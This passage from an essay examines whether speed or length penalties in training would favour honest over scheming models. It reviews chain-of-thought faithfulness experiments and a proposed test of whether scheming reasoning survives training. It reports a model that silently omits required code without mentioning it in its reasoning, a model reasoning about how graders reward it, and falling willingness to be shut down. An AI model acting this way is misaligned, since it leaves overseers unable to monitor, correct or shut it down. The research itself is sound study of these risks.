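A strong penalty may also make models perform worse. *Musings on the Speed Prior* cites *double descent*, an effect in which test performance worsens as a network grows toward the smallest size that fits its training data perfectly, then improves as it grows further. If larger networks are slower, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing the worst possible size. Hubinger answers that the problem applies to total computation but not to depth, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. A commenter adds that double descent experiments mostly vary width, which hardly affects how many steps a network performs in sequence.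 The evidence therefore counts against penalizing size but not depth.

### Networks of fixed size

Most of this theory compares programs of different lengths and running times, but developers of a standard neural network choose the number of layers and parameters in advance, and training only changes the parameters' values. In a network that reads its input and answers in a single pass, every setting of the parameters takes the same number of multiplications, so a speed penalty is the same for the honest model and the deceptive one. In the 2024 discussion, a critic concluded that Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and preferences for small circuits are all irrelevant to deep learning.

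Hubinger replied that the theory is easy to restrict to programs of a fixed size, and that he usually does this. The critic asked for an example, since it's unclear how preferring small circuits would help choose among circuits of the same size. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* suggests replacing both speed and simplicity with a program's probability under the random settings from which training starts.

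Carlsmith replies more directly that extra reasoning can reduce a model's reward. In a network with 1,000 layers, a model that uses ten of them to decide whether to cooperate has only 990 left for the task. An honest model could use all 1,000 and perform better. This requires no explicit penalty on time, but the task has to be hard enough for the extra ten layers to matter, because both models would get full reward on an easy one.

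The critic is right that a literal speed prior doesn't describe this kind of training. The remaining claim is about scarce computation, and whether it holds depends on how much spare computation the training leaves the model.

### When models reason at variable length

*Reasoning models* write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each token takes another pass through the network, so the parameters affect the running time by determining how much the model writes. This partly answers the objection that a network of fixed size takes the same time whatever its parameters are, and a developer can penalize the number of tokens directly.

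Training does not penalize long reasoning by default. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) explains that standard reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gives a correct answer of 50 tokens the same reward as one of 2,000. Some training even encourages longer reasoning. This is the least favorable setting for the speed argument, because a model can use thousands of tokens to think about its situation without penalty.

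*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) concludes that speed costs probably didn't matter for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model trained in this way. Yet the written reasoning of such models mostly showed no scheming in ordinary training environments. The post suggests this is because the models learned to reason mainly from human text, in which people who work hard on a math problem are rarely plotting something. It also suggests that short and long reasoning are likely to have similar aims because the same parameters produce both. A commenter disputes part of the evidence, citing an OpenAI model that reasoned at great length about how its graders would reward it. The author replies that those examples come from environments designed to provoke rule-breaking.

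Companies have a separate reason to shorten reasoning, because every token costs money. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three common methods under the same training setup:

- ThinkPrune cuts the model off at a maximum length, much like the limit in K^t.
- L1 gives the model a target length and penalizes deviations in either direction.
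- A group length penalty compares each answer with others that the model has written to the same problem.

L1 also penalizes answers that are too short, so it isn't really a speed penalty. The paper finds that shortening a model's reasoning does not always make it harder to tell from that reasoning what the model is doing.

Luc Feron and a coauthor report a more detailed experiment in *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 2,400 math problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight answers, and each answer received the reward

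R = accuracy × (1 − α × s(z)), with z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct answers to the same problem. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets 0.8, and one a standard deviation longer gets about 0.71.

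The main test used 5,000 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, another model judged whether the written reasoning openly relied on the hint. The share that did, called the *faithfulness* rate, rose as the penalty shortened the reasoning. It also rose in two other small models.

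An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), reported the opposite. It searched the reasoning for words like "Stanford" and "professor", a method that also counts answers that mention the hint but claim to ignore it. Feron and his coauthor reproduced nearly all of its results with that method, but only after trying the hint in several places in the question. With their own method, they found that faithfulness increased even in the earlier paper's models. The effect of a length penalty on a model's openness therefore depends partly on how openness is defined.

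Shorter reasoning was already more faithful before training, so the penalty might have increased faithfulness simply by making the model write short reasoning more often. To check this, they applied the original model's faithfulness at each length to the new distribution of lengths. For the strongest penalty in this comparison, the shift in lengths accounted for only about 41 percent of the increase. They have no convincing explanation for the rest.

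The model also took more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one, the original model checked every word and was right 94 percent of the time. After training with the penalty, accuracy fell to 84 percent, and in half of the wrong answers the model had considered only whole paragraphs. With 100 attempts each, a difference this large would be unusual by chance, but not extremely so. When told to work step by step, the trained model went back to checking every word.

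In a programming task, the model had to move one function out of a long block of code and return the complete result. After training with the penalty, it often stopped before copying the rest of the code. When later parts also needed changes, it included them. Its written reasoning never mentioned the decision to leave code out, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed it.

With these shortcuts, the model skips work that seems unnecessary, like the program that checks only neighboring spheres. The shortcuts aren't evidence of deception. On 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception, the models more often refused without explaining why, but the overall refusal rate hardly changed. A comparison on 100 ordinary conversations found no clear differences.

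*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* also proves that, in an idealized setting, the best possible model under a length penalty still answers every training problem correctly, and its answers get shorter on average. But the proof assumes that the model's responses to each problem can be set independently of its responses to all the others. Such a model is in effect a lookup table, so the guarantee doesn't extend to new problems, which is where an honest model and a deceptive one would differ.

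Two other studies vary the length of reasoning and examine safety. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens, chosen at random between 0 and 4,000. But the reward also includes a safety score from another model, so an improvement in safety would not show the effect of the length penalty alone.

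*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) varies how long models reason after training is finished. As reasoning got longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent. For OpenAI's o3, the share of answers with the desired safety properties rose slightly, from 72 to 76 percent. These percentages don't show whether shorter or longer reasoning is safer, because a short answer may hide an inclination that a longer one would reveal. Without any reasoning, Claude tended to dismiss the question by denying that it had a sense of self-preservation.

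None of these experiments tests whether a speed penalty makes training produce an honest model rather than a deceptive one. Such a test would require training models with and without the penalty, in a setting where both kinds could plausibly arise, and a reliable way to tell them apart afterward.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* proposes a simpler experiment but does not run it. The experiment would take a model that begins its reasoning with a short passage of scheming and train it with a mild length penalty for about as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained. The author estimates a 75 percent chance that the scheming would survive.

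The reward formula from the Qwen experiment suggests why. Suppose the passage takes 100 tokens and the lengths of correct answers have a standard deviation of 3,000. With α = 0.4, an answer of average length loses only about 0.003 in reward by including the passage. An accuracy gain of less than half a percentage point would offset that. And if all eight answers include the passage, the average length also rises by 100 tokens, so the penalty doesn't change.
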